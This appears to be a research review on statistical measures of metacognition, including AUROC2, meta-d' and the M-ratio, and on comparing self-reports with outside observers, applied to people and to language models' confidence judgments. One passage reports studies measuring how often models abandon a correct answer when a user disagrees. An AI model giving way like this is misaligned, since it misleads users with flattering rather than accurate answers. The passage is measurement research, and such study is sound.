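AUROC2 is also the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence ratings give 0.5, and ratings that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones give 1. If she had rated only 40% of her wrong answers high, her AUROC2 would have been 0.70.

Researchers have tried the simpler approach of reusing the formula for d' and subtracting $z(0.60)$ from $z(0.80)$. The formula assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers each form a bell curve with the same spread, but the criterion cuts the original curves in two. For instance, the right "B" answers come only from the part of the B curve above the criterion. Fleming and Lau report that the resulting score changes with confidence bias, which it was supposed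 to avoid.

AUROC2 does not need this assumption, but task difficulty distorts it. On a hard task, more of the right answers are lucky guesses. Guggenmos (2021) points out in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that even an ideal judge of her own accuracy can't predict which of her guesses will be right, so her AUROC2 must fall as the task gets harder.

The size of this effect follows from signal detection theory. Take three ideal observers who use all the evidence behind their answers when rating confidence, and who each give high confidence to 80% of their right answers:

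| d' | Accuracy | Wrong answers with high confidence | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 63% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 84% | 38% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 93% | 15% | 0.83 |

All three judge their own answers as well as anyone could in their position. Their AUROC2 scores differ because they differ in how well they do the task, so a researcher who compared only those scores would wrongly conclude that they differ greatly in self-knowledge.

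### The ideal observer as a yardstick

Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed meta-d', a measure that takes task difficulty into account, in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the real person's confidence pattern.

An ideal observer rates her confidence high whenever the evidence is far enough from her criterion. If the criterion is midway between the two curves and she requires a distance of at least $k$ on either side, her type 2 rates are

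$$\text{type 2 hit rate} = \frac{\Phi(d'/2 - k)}{\Phi(d'/2)} \qquad\qquad \text{type 2 false alarm rate} = \frac{\Phi(-d'/2 - k)}{\Phi(-d'/2)}$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of $x$. The numerators are the shares of trials she gets right with high confidence and wrong with high confidence. The denominators are the shares she gets right and wrong overall.

With a d' of 2 and a type 2 hit rate of 80%, the formulas give $k$ = 0.55 and the type 2 false alarm rate of 38% in the table above. The person in the example had high confidence in 60% of her wrong answers, so she did considerably worse than ideal. To measure how much worse, we set the left-hand sides of the formulas to her actual rates, 0.80 and 0.60, and solve for d' and $k$. This gives a d' of 1.12 and $k$ = 0.38.

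We can check this by working forwards again. An ideal observer with a d' of 1.12 is right on 71.2% of trials and both right and highly confident on 57.0%, which gives a type 2 hit rate of 57.0/71.2, or 80%. The observer is wrong on 28.8% of trials and both wrong and highly confident on 17.3%, which gives a type 2 false alarm rate of 17.3/28.8, or 60%. So our person is right 84% of the time, but her confidence ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones only as well as those of an ideal observer who is right 71% of the time.

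Since meta-d' and d' are in the same units, we can divide one by the other:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'} = \frac{1.12}{2.0} = 0.56$$

If she gives high confidence to only 40% of her wrong answers, meta-d' rises to 1.93 and the M-ratio to 0.97, which is almost ideal. She is still very confident in those mistakes because the evidence on those trials was misleading and she had no other information.

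Real data usually involve more than two ratings and a criterion that isn't exactly in the middle, so normally no single d' fits all the points on the curve. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) describes software that instead finds the meta-d' under which the observed ratings are most probable. The software keeps the criterion's relative position (the criterion divided by d') the same for the ideal observer as for the real one.

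### What the ratio means

An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings separate right from wrong as well as signal detection theory allows, given the person's skill at the task. People usually score somewhat lower. In the original 2012 experiment, which used a visual task, participants scored close to 1 but significantly below it. In a large public collection of confidence studies, Guggenmos found a median of about 0.8 among participants with at least 400 trials and reasonable accuracy.

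The M-ratio is a convenient but inexact summary of how much of the evidence available for a decision is lost when people judge their confidence. Fleming and Lau read a ratio of 0.7 as a 30% loss, but in a simulation in Maniscalco and Lau's 2014 chapter, the ratio fell further than the signal did. They gave a simulated observer a d' of 2 and, before it rated its confidence, added random noise with the same standard deviation as the evidence. Doing the original task with this noisier evidence would give a d' of 2/√2, or about 1.41, so in this sense 71% of the signal survived. But meta-d' was 1.07, for an M-ratio of only 0.53.

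*New look at computing meta-d'*, a conference abstract on the same algorithm, reports a similar problem in which a true departure of 10% could appear as 30% at a d' of 1.16.

Meta-d' also can't distinguish between possible causes of a low ratio. Someone may have noisy access to the evidence, or she may have good access but keep changing how much evidence she requires for a high rating. Maniscalco and Lau therefore call the measure "descriptive but not explanatory."

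The ratio can exceed 1 when a person learns something after answering. She may notice that she pressed the wrong key, for instance, or keep thinking about the pattern before she rates her confidence. Her confidence then draws on information that her answer didn't use. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) warns that features of the experiment can also push the ratio up or down, so a ratio above or below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that information was gained or lost.

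Dividing by d' isn't always appropriate, either. Suppose two people both have a meta-d' of 1, but one has a d' of 1 and the other a d' of 2. Only the first makes full use of her evidence, but Maniscalco and Lau note that both people's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. A client deciding which of an adviser's answers to double-check will find meta-d' or AUROC2 more useful, while a psychologist studying self-monitoring will usually want the M-ratio.

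### Task performance and confidence bias

Rahnev compared 17 measures of metacognition on data from six large experiments in which people made visual judgments with two possible answers. Every measure had at least one of the problems he tested for.

To test whether each measure depends on task performance, he compared its values in the hardest and easiest conditions of three experiments and expressed the difference in standard deviations. As the task got easier, AUROC2 rose by 2.29 on average and meta-d' by 2.47. The M-ratio, which divides meta-d' by d', fell by only 0.18, so the division removes most of the dependence but slightly overcorrects. Some researchers instead subtract d' from meta-d', but this worked less well, with the difference falling by 0.58. Guggenmos also found that the M-ratio declines a little as d' increases.

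To test the effect of confidence bias, Rahnev recoded participants' ratings to make them look more or less confident without changing their answers. The more confident versions scored higher, by 0.51 standard deviations on AUROC2 and 0.27 on M-ratio. AUROC2 depends on bias because researchers never have the whole curve. In theory, a more confident person only moves to another point on the same curve, which leaves the area under it unchanged. With two confidence ratings, however, an ideal observer with a d' of 2 gets an AUROC2 of 0.71 if she gives high confidence to 80% of her right answers, and 0.64 if she gives it to 30%. Her M-ratio is 1 in both cases, as long as the assumptions behind it hold.

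*Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* reports simulations and experiments in which the M-ratio also changed depending on whether people favored speed or accuracy. Rahnev still considers the M-ratio a good default because no other measure clearly outperformed it, but he recommends reporting at least one other measure alongside it.

### The equal-variance assumption

The calculation of meta-d' normally assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. This is plausible when a person chooses between two similar patterns, but less so when she has to say whether a faint pattern was present, because the strength of the signal may vary across the trials that contain it.

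*An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* simulated cases where the assumption of equal widths fails. Unequal widths had little effect on the type 2 curve for "present" answers but a large effect on the curve for "absent" answers. This could partly explain an earlier finding that people are worse at judging their accuracy when they report seeing nothing. People may monitor these answers as well as others but have differently shaped evidence for them.

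The same ratings often fit both explanations. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco therefore recommends assuming equal widths unless researchers can estimate the widths without confidence ratings. They could do this, for example, by changing the rewards for each answer and measuring how the hit and false alarm rates respond.

Meta-d' also requires a task with two possible answers. Researchers sometimes apply it to open-ended questions by relabeling each response as correct or incorrect, but Servajean and Servajean warn that this may violate the measure's assumptions. AUROC2 works with any kind of question, so it is a good choice when meta-d' doesn't apply, provided the people or conditions being compared are about equally accurate.

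### How many trials are enough?

The type 2 false alarm rate is calculated only from wrong answers, which are often scarce. Someone who gives 100 answers and is right 84% of the time makes only 16 mistakes. If she has high confidence in ten of those mistakes and in 80% of her right answers, her M-ratio is 0.50. If she has high confidence in nine of the mistakes instead, it is 0.64, so a single rating can change the result by more than a quarter.

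Guggenmos found that 2.4% of participants with at least 400 trials had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, these figures rose to 4% and 10%. The M-ratio is even less reliable on very hard tasks, because dividing by a d' close to zero can produce almost any number. Rahnev advises aiming for a d' above 1, or an accuracy above about 69%.

Rahnev also measured reliability by scoring each person's odd and even trials separately and correlating the two scores. Across the 17 measures, the average correlation was 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. Scores from different days agreed much less. The day-to-day reliability of the M-ratio, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400. This result comes from a single experiment. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing conditions and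 ideally 400 or more for comparing people. Even 400 may be too few to treat someone's M-ratio as a stable trait.

### Mixing easy and hard questions

Running more trials doesn't remove the bias that comes from varying the difficulty of the questions. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, compared experiments that continually adjust the difficulty to keep participants at a certain accuracy with experiments at one fixed difficulty. Continual adjustment inflated scores on every measure they examined, including AUROC2, meta-d' and the M-ratio.

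As an extreme case, suppose half of the trials are easy, with a d' of 3, and half are hard, with a d' of 1. A person gives high confidence to every easy trial and low confidence to every hard one. Within each half, her ratings never vary, so they can't separate her right answers from her wrong ones, and her AUROC2 is exactly 0.5. But when the trials are pooled, 57% of her right answers have high confidence and only 18% of her wrong ones do, which inflates her AUROC2 to 0.70 and her M-ratio to 0.97.

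She has nearly ideal knowledge of her own accuracy under the usual interpretation, but anyone who could see which trials were easy would have given the same ratings.

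## How is an outside observer added to the score?

Confidence ratings that only follow question difficulty can earn the same score as ratings that contain more information. Suppose two students, Eva and Finn, take a quiz with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each gets 45 of the easy questions and 15 of the hard ones right, and marks every answer as confident or not. Eva is confident about all the easy questions and none of the hard ones. Finn is confident about all the easy questions and 17 of the hard ones, 10 of which he got right.

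| | Right answers marked confident | Wrong answers marked confident | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, whole quiz | 45 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 0.81 |
| Finn, whole quiz | 55 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 0.81 |
| Eva, hard questions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 35 | 0.50 |
| Finn, hard questions | 10 of 15 | 7 of 35 | 0.73 |

Their teacher can also score 0.81 without seeing any answers, by sorting the questions into easy and hard and predicting that the students got the easy ones right. Eva may have consulted a real feeling of certainty, but her ratings are the same as the teacher's. Finn has some idea which hard questions he got right, but we can see this only when we score the hard questions separately.

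Language models of similar size also tend to get the same questions wrong. In *Masked by Consensus*, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. A model's confidence could therefore score well on an ordinary test even if it only reflected how hard each question is for models in general.

### The feeling of knowing

Memory researchers faced this problem decades ago. People who can't recall an answer often feel that they would recognize it, which psychologists call the feeling of knowing. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio et al., 1986) tested whether such feelings predict a person's memory better than general statistics do.

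In the study, 168 students answered questions such as "What is the capital of Chile?" until each had missed between 12 and 21. The students then ranked their missed questions by comparing them with one another and saying each time which answer they were more likely to recognize. Then they took a test on the same questions. Some picked the answer from four or eight options, some tried to relearn it after seeing it for one second, and some tried to identify it as it flashed on a screen for longer and longer.

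The researchers compared the student's ranking with two others. One used the average feeling of knowing of other people who had missed the same question. The other used item difficulty, the share of people in an earlier sample who had recalled the answer. They scored each ranking with a gamma correlation, which looks at pairs of questions with different test results and ignores ties:

$$G = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{pairs in the right order} + \text{pairs in the wrong order}}$$

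A gamma of 0 means that the ranking puts half of the pairs in the right order, which is no better than guessing. The equivalent AUROC2 is 0.5.

| Ranking | Average gamma | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | .38 | 69% |
| Student's own feeling of knowing | .28 | 64% |
| Other people's feeling of knowing | .12 | 56% |

So an outsider who looked up how many other people knew each answer could predict the student's memory better than the student could. The difference was clear in the two recognition groups but absent for relearning. The students' feelings also agreed more closely with those of other people who had missed the questions (.41) than with their own test results. Readers of the job applicant's file had likewise agreed with strangers more than with the facts.

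Item difficulty was a better predictor of which answers a student would recognize than the student's own judgments, and careless ratings can't explain this. Nelson and colleagues repeated 12 of the comparisons in two of the groups. Students gave the same answer 83% of the time, and most of the changes involved questions that were tied or adjacent in the ranking. Judgments were very consistent for questions far apart in a student's ranking, but item difficulty was still the better predictor for those questions.

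But the students did know something that the statistics left out. Among pairs of questions that were about equally difficult for people in general, their feelings had a gamma of .34 with their test results, while the small remaining differences in item difficulty had a gamma of only .08. Item difficulty also added something to the students' rankings. When a student ranked two questions equally, it still predicted which one he would recognize, with a gamma of .28. Like Finn, the students had information of their own, but they apparently made poor use of the information available to everyone.

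The participants' private information may have been ordinary. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a student who remembers whether he took geography in high school. Averages over many people can't reflect one student's history, but an observer who knew his school record could use it just as well as he could. Nelson and colleagues count such knowledge as privileged access because another person might not have it. This standard is looser than requiring someone to do better than an outsider with the same information.

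### Watching someone else remember

A fairer observer would at least watch the person try to answer. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993), 106 people tried to answer general-information questions, predicted which of the missed answers they would recognize, and took a multiple-choice test. For each person, an observer who had watched the attempts and a judge who knew almost nothing about the person also predicted which missed answers that person would recognize.

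The participants predicted most accurately, followed by the observers and then the judges. Both the participants' and the observers' predictions were related to whether the person gave a wrong answer or none, how long she took before giving none, and how plausible a wrong answer was. Anyone watching could notice these things, so some of the participants' advantage over the judges came from visible behavior. The rest is better evidence of privileged access, but an observer who has watched a stranger take one quiz knows much less about her past than she does.

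Vesonder and Voss (1985), in *On the ability to predict one's own responses while learning*, found almost no advantage in predicting one's own recall. Their participants worked in groups of three. The Learner studied 48 sentences over four rounds, each followed by a test, and predicted which ones he would recall. The Listener heard the Learner's answers on the tests and also predicted his recall. The Observer predicted it without hearing the answers. The Learner's predictions were hardly more accurate than the Listener's, and both were more accurate than the Observer's.

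This suggests that most of the Learner's advantage over the Observer came from knowing which sentences he had recalled in the previous round. If the experiment had included only the Observer, its results would have looked like good evidence of privileged access. However, the predictions were only "yes" or "no", so they couldn't capture finer judgments. Later experiments with a scale from 0 to 100% found an advantage for learners, even over observers who were told which items the learner had recalled on the last test.

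*Predicting others' memory performance* (2017) likewise reports an advantage for the self. In its three experiments, people judged how likely various cues were to help others remember a word. They did better than chance but worse than people judging their own memories, which the paper attributes to a lack of access to the idiosyncratic ways others process what they study.

Observers can also fail because they don't know what to do with the information they have. In *Metacognition and mindreading*, Koriat and Ackerman (2010) had students study word pairs for as long as they liked and estimate their chance of recalling each one. The same students watched a video of someone else studying and estimated her chances. They couldn't see her word pairs, but they could see how long she spent on each. The researchers had edited the video so that she spent either five or ten seconds on each pair, at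 random.

When students judged themselves, they gave lower estimates to the pairs they had studied for longer, with an average gamma of −.40. This was reasonable, because people spend more time on difficult pairs and still forget more of them. The students later recalled 83% of the pairs they had studied quickly and 72% of the others. Students who watched the video before doing the task hardly used study time at all, with a gamma of −.06, while those who had already done the task used it heavily, with a gamma of −.51.

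Nearly all the students believed they had based their estimates for themselves on how closely the two words were related. They seem to have discovered the rule about study time by noticing their own estimates. In another experiment, other students studied the pairs without estimating anything, and their gamma for the video was only −.12.

Because the study times in the video were random, there was no true recall to check the observers' estimates against, so we can't calculate a self-advantage. But the experiment shows that giving observers the same information isn't always enough. If a learner beats an observer who hasn't realized that slow study predicts forgetting, the learner may only have a better theory, and could lose the advantage as soon as the observer learns the rule.

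### Setting up the comparison

These studies suggest a procedure for comparing self-reports with an observer's predictions:

1. Have both judge the same items, and check them against the same ground truth.
2. Give the observer everything the self-reporter could have used apart from access to herself. Depending on the task, this might include the questions, the answers, earlier results and the time taken. In the temperature experiment, Song and colleagues gave the outsiders the sentence and a description of the prompt.
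3. Let the observer practice, or train it, if the self-reporter has had practice or training.
4. Use the same rating scale and the same score for both. A finer scale can raise AUROC2 without any difference in access.
5. Subtract the observer's score from the self-report's score to get the self-advantage, and calculate the uncertainty of the difference itself.

The last step matters because both scores go up or down depending on which questions are in the test. Suppose that each score has a standard error of 0.04 and that the self-advantage is 0.06. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.057, and the self-advantage could easily be due to chance. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible when both scores come from the same questions, the standard error is only 0.025, and the self-advantage is more than twice that.

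To take advantage of this, researchers can repeatedly draw random samples of the questions, calculate both scores on each sample, and see how much the difference varies. *Masked by Consensus* instead divides the data into ten parts and runs a paired test on the scores from each part. It compares the model with the best of several outside predictors, and also reports how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score the model closes:

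$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{observer}}{1 - \text{observer}}$$

Improving an AUROC2 from 0.90 to 0.95 closes half of the gap, whereas improving it from 0.60 to 0.65 closes only an eighth.

### What the report adds

The self-advantage can be zero even when a self-report contains information that the observer lacks. Finn and his teacher both score 0.81, but we can raise AUROC2 to 0.86 by combining their judgments, trusting Finn's answers to the easy questions most, then his answers to the hard questions he was confident about, and then the rest. Combining Eva's ratings with the teacher's leaves it at 0.81.

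Partial correlation measures this contribution. It is the correlation between the self-report $S$ and the truth $Y$ after removing the part of each that a straight line can predict from the observer's judgment $O$:

$$r_{SY\cdot O} = \frac{r_{SY} - r_{SO}\,r_{OY}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SO}^2)(1-r_{OY}^2)}}$$

If we count "right", "confident" and "easy" as 1 and their opposites as 0, Finn's ratings have a correlation of .64 with his results and .70 with the teacher's judgments, and the teacher's judgments have a correlation of .61 with his results. The partial correlation between Finn's ratings and his results, controlling for the teacher's judgments, is therefore .38. Eva's ratings are identical to the teacher's judgments, so removing what those judgments predict leaves no variation in her ratings to correlate with her results.

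Conditional mutual information does the same job without assuming straight lines. It measures how much the self-report reduces our uncertainty about the truth when we already know the observer's judgment:

$$I(S;Y\mid O) = H(Y\mid O) - H(Y\mid S,O)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome we are certain of has none. Since each student gets 60% of the answers right, we start with 0.971 bits of uncertainty about whether each answer is right. The teacher's judgment reduces this to 0.675 bits on average. Finn's rating reduces it to 0.603, so it adds 0.072 bits of information per question, while Eva's adds none. With real data, the simplest estimates of the added information are biased upwards, because random patterns in a small sample look like information. Researchers can shuffle the self-reports among questions with the same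 observer judgment to see how large an estimate chance alone produces.

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, use a related measure called McFadden's pseudo-R². They fit a statistical model that predicts a language model's success from its stated confidence, add another self-rating, and measure how much the fit improves. Adding the model's rating of how much effort a task had taken raised pseudo-R² by up to 0.14. Because both ratings came from the same model, this isn't a test of privileged access, and they don't present it as one. But the calculation works equally well if it starts from an observer's prediction. For Finn, pseudo-R² would rise from 0.30 to 0.38.

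In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) calculated partial correlations for language models. They asked models to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees. They used the average measured behavior of other models in place of a single observer. Controlling for this average, direct self-reports had a partial correlation of .04 with the model's behavior, indistinguishable from zero. When the models saw the exact test questions before predicting, the partial correlation was .12 (95% confidence interval .05 to .20).

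The second result is positive, but Blandfort and Pawar caution that it need not reflect self-knowledge. A model may notice something in the questions that helps predict any model's behavior but that the average misses. Partial correlation credits the self-report with any predictive information the average misses, including information a better observer could have supplied.

### How accurate could anyone be?

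A low score can also mean that the ground truth is unreliable, for example because of lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test. To reduce such guesses, Nelson and colleagues gave one group eight options instead of four.

The same problem arises when researchers measure how often a language model does something. Suppose a model abandons correct answers 30% of the time on average, and that its true rate varies between school subjects with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If researchers test it 20 times in each subject, the measured rates will typically be off by about 10 points. Even someone who knew all the true rates couldn't perfectly predict the measured ones. The best correlation anyone can expect, called the noise ceiling, is

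$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of true rates}}{\text{variance of true rates} + \text{variance of measurement errors}}}$$

This comes to about .71 in the example. With 80 tests per subject, the typical error falls to 5 points and the ceiling rises to about .89.

Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate each correlation's ceiling, the highest value that measurement noise would allow. They left out cases where a model's behavior was too noisy or too constant to predict. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions of their own behavior correlated with their actual behavior at .24 on average. The typical correlation was 27% of its ceiling, so measurement noise explains only part of the poor performance.

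Noise lowers the observer's score too, and it shrinks the self-advantage, which is the difference between the model's score and the observer's. If a model's predictions would correlate at .80 with its true rates and an observer's would correlate at .50, a ceiling of .70 lowers these to .56 and .35, and the self-advantage falls from .30 to .21. A study with noisy measurements can therefore miss a real advantage, but measuring the same behavior more times will help.

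More measurements won't help if there is hardly anything specific to the model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much reliable variation in a model's behavior remains after accounting for the average behavior of other models:

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{others}}}{\text{ceiling}}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{others}}$ is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average of the others. The result was only about 0.04 for tests of which subjects a model answers correctly, because models largely agree on what is hard. It was as high as 0.97 for some tests of whether models follow a policy while using tools to carry out tasks. A self-advantage of zero is much more informative in the second kind of test. Even there, the result is an upper limit, because a model may be unable to report some of its peculiarities.

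### Weak and strong observers

An observer who judges less accurately than the self-reporter will make the self-reporter appear to have privileged access. Suppose Eva's teacher puts ten of the easy questions in the hard pile and ten of the hard ones in the easy pile, regardless of how she answered them. His AUROC2 falls to about 0.69, which gives Eva a self-advantage of 0.12, although her ratings still reflect only the questions' difficulty.

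Partial correlation doesn't fix this, because controlling for a poor estimate of difficulty leaves most of the effect of difficulty in place. When we control for the teacher's flawed judgments, Eva's ratings have a partial correlation of .53 with her results, which is higher than Finn's .38 with a perfect teacher.

Human observers are often poor at judging how hard a question is for other people. Nelson and colleagues cite a study in which students estimated how many people would know the answers to various questions. For questions the students couldn't answer themselves, their estimates rose by only 0.24 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in the true share. The participants who did worse than the item-difficulty statistics might well have beaten a person who had to guess those statistics. Good observers for a language model therefore include simple predictors trained on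 the questions and past results. Singh and colleagues found that such a predictor, given only the model's numerical encoding of the input text, could match the model's own performance in the tasks they studied.

A very strong observer creates the opposite problem, because it can hide a model's privileged access. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. This rules out a large practical advantage for Llama, but Qwen may have predicted better simply because it knew more of the answers. Llama may still have private knowledge about which of its answers were guesses.

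*Masked by Consensus* points out another way that comparison with an observer can hide a model's private knowledge. If two models usually succeed on the same questions, the observer's internal signs of its own success also predict the other model's success. The observer can then match the accuracy of the other model's self-report by using privileged access to itself. People do something similar. Koriat and Ackerman describe an experiment by Kelley and Jacoby in which participants predicted how hard others would find anagrams. They were quite accurate, but much less so when the solutions were printed alongside, presumably because they could no longer try the puzzles themselves. For models, one remedy is to test on questions where the two models' results differ.

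Researchers can also have two models predict both themselves and each other. Suppose that A predicts itself with an accuracy of 0.80 and B with 0.78, while B predicts itself with 0.74 and A with 0.72. A is the better judge, and if we looked only at predictions about A, we would find a self-advantage of 0.08. For predictions about B it is −0.04. The average is

$$\frac{(0.80 - 0.72) + (0.74 - 0.78)}{2} = 0.02$$

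This cancels A's general skill if that skill helps equally with both targets, but it leaves the advantage that each model gets from resembling itself. A convincing test therefore also needs an observer that closely resembles the target.

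## Do language models know better than other models when their answers are right?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that models could judge fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice questions were right. Many researchers have since tried to get better confidence judgments from models, often assuming that a model knows something about its own answers that nobody else does. To test this assumption, they need to score the model's confidence and an outside observer's confidence in the same way.

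### Measuring a model's confidence

Researchers commonly measure confidence in one of four ways:

- Stated confidence: the prompt asks the model for a number, such as a percentage. This works even when a company gives outsiders access only to the model's text.
- Probability of "yes": the researcher shows the model a question and an answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability that the model gives to "yes" as its next token.
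- Answer probability: the researcher averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average is −0.51, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.6.
- Repeated judgments: the researcher asks the model many times, at a high temperature, whether it is right, and counts how often it says yes.

Stated confidence is clearly a self-report, but answer probability is a by-product of writing the answer. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) calls answer probability a measure of fluency rather than a purely metacognitive signal.

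Servajean and Servajean asked three models to state their confidence from 1 to 5 after answering questions with two possible answers. The models judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model did at least 10,000 trials per task, so the estimates are much more precise than most estimates for people. The table shows M-ratios, with AUROC2 in brackets:

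| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.69 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.85) |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.63) | 0.77 (0.67) |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 (0.77) | 0.71 (0.57) | 0.69 (0.55) |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1, the value for an ideal observer. They are roughly similar to the median of about 0.8 that Guggenmos found for people, although the tasks were very different.

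AUROC2 and M-ratio can lead to opposite conclusions. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on the second but a lower M-ratio. DeepSeek's d' was 3.2 and Mistral's was 2.3, so DeepSeek had more evidence about the right answer, but its confidence ratings used a smaller share of it. Mistral's ratings on the missing-word task are nearly useless for deciding which answers to check, even though its M-ratio is fairly high at 0.69.

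*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that models' confidence is generally weak to moderate at separating right answers from wrong ones. It also describes reports of models doing better than people on particular tasks, such as predicting American football results, but these experiments tended to use fewer than 50 items.

### The rating scale changes the score

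Models tend to repeat a few numbers when they give their confidence as a percentage. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, but was right on only 79% of those.

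Dai and Wang then changed the rating scale. Ratings from 0 to 20 gave every model a higher M-ratio than ratings from 0 to 100, with GPT-5.2 rising from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Ratings from 0 to 5 gave lower values. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between these scales. On a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69. The models also had trouble with unusual ranges. When the prompt asked for a number from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave one well outside that range in 21% of its responses.

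A low score for stated confidence may therefore mean that a model uses the scale badly, not that it lacks information about its accuracy. This also affects comparisons between models, because a scale that suits the observer may not suit the model it is judging. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison with several scales, or by using the probability the model assigns to "yes", which doesn't require it to pick a number.

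### Answers that aren't A or B

Many M-ratios reported for language models have a more basic problem. Meta-d' requires a task with two possible answers, but questions such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" can't be divided into the A trials and B trials needed to calculate d'.

If researchers instead treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of trial and high or low confidence as the response, d' measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as meta-d' does. Dividing meta-d' by d' then provides very little information.

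The ratio of meta-d' to d' can depend on how widely a model's confidence scores are spread rather than on how well the model judges itself. Suppose the scores for wrong answers form a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores for right answers form one with mean 1. In a simplified version of the calculation, d' comes from a cutoff at 0.5 and meta-d' from a cutoff at 1.5. If the curves are equally wide, d', meta-d' and their ratio are all 1. The ratio would still be 1 if the curves were much further apart and confidence were far more informative. With the means at 0 and 1, the ratio becomes 1.22 if the standard deviation for right answers is 1.25, and 0.78 if it is 0.8.

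Cacioli originally reported M-ratios for answers to open-ended questions, then withdrew them for this reason. The data came from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures each. The M-ratios turned out to follow the relative widths of the two curves almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of .95. Cacioli replaced them with the mutual information between correctness and confidence, divided by the entropy of correctness:

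$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

This is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that goes away when we learn the confidence score. In the earlier quiz example, knowing which answers Eva was confident about reduces the uncertainty from 0.971 bits to 0.675, so her ratio is 0.30. The calculation needs no bell curves and works for any kind of question. These are the results for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, at a temperature of 1:

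| Model | Accuracy | Share of uncertainty removed | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 48% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 58% | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63% | 0.15 | 0.76 |

The change of measure reversed the direction of the comparison between models, and a later correction to the marking undermined another result. The marking program often missed a correct name inside a longer sentence, so it rejected 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. With these marks, less accurate models appeared to have more informative confidence. With better marks, this pattern weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on a second set of questions. Four models are too few to establish such a pattern anyway, but the correction shows how much a confidence score depends on accurate marking.

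The new measure and AUROC2 ranked the four models in the same order, so researchers who want a simple score for open-ended questions can use AUROC2. The confidence scores were also useful for choosing which questions to answer. If the base version of Llama had answered only the half it was most confident about, its accuracy would have risen from 48% to 74%.

Before relying on an M-ratio for a language model, then, we should check that the task had two possible answers and that d' was calculated from the model's choices between them. The results from Servajean and Servajean meet both conditions. Dai and Wang calculated d' from confidence ratings and correctness, so their M-ratios don't have the usual meaning. Their finding about 0–20 scales has some other support, because calibration improved too. The fall on the 60–100 scale is harder to interpret because they rescaled all ratings to run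 from 0 to 1 and used fixed cutoffs, including one at 0.9. A rating of 95 is above that cutoff on a 0–100 scale but becomes 0.875 on a 60–100 scale, so a model could get a different score without changing its ratings.

Another example comes from Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, which compared two versions of Llama-3-8B that stored the same model's parameters with different precision. Both answered the same 3,000 open-ended questions. The M-ratio for questions about the arts was 0.61 in one version and 1.54 in the other, and the rankings of the four subjects by M-ratio were completely uncorrelated. The rankings by AUROC2 were identical. Cacioli concluded that precision changes the M-ratio through its effect on d'. Given the later criticism, it is doubtful that these M-ratios measured anything about self-knowledge in the first place.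 (All the d' values were also below 1, the minimum that Rahnev recommends.)

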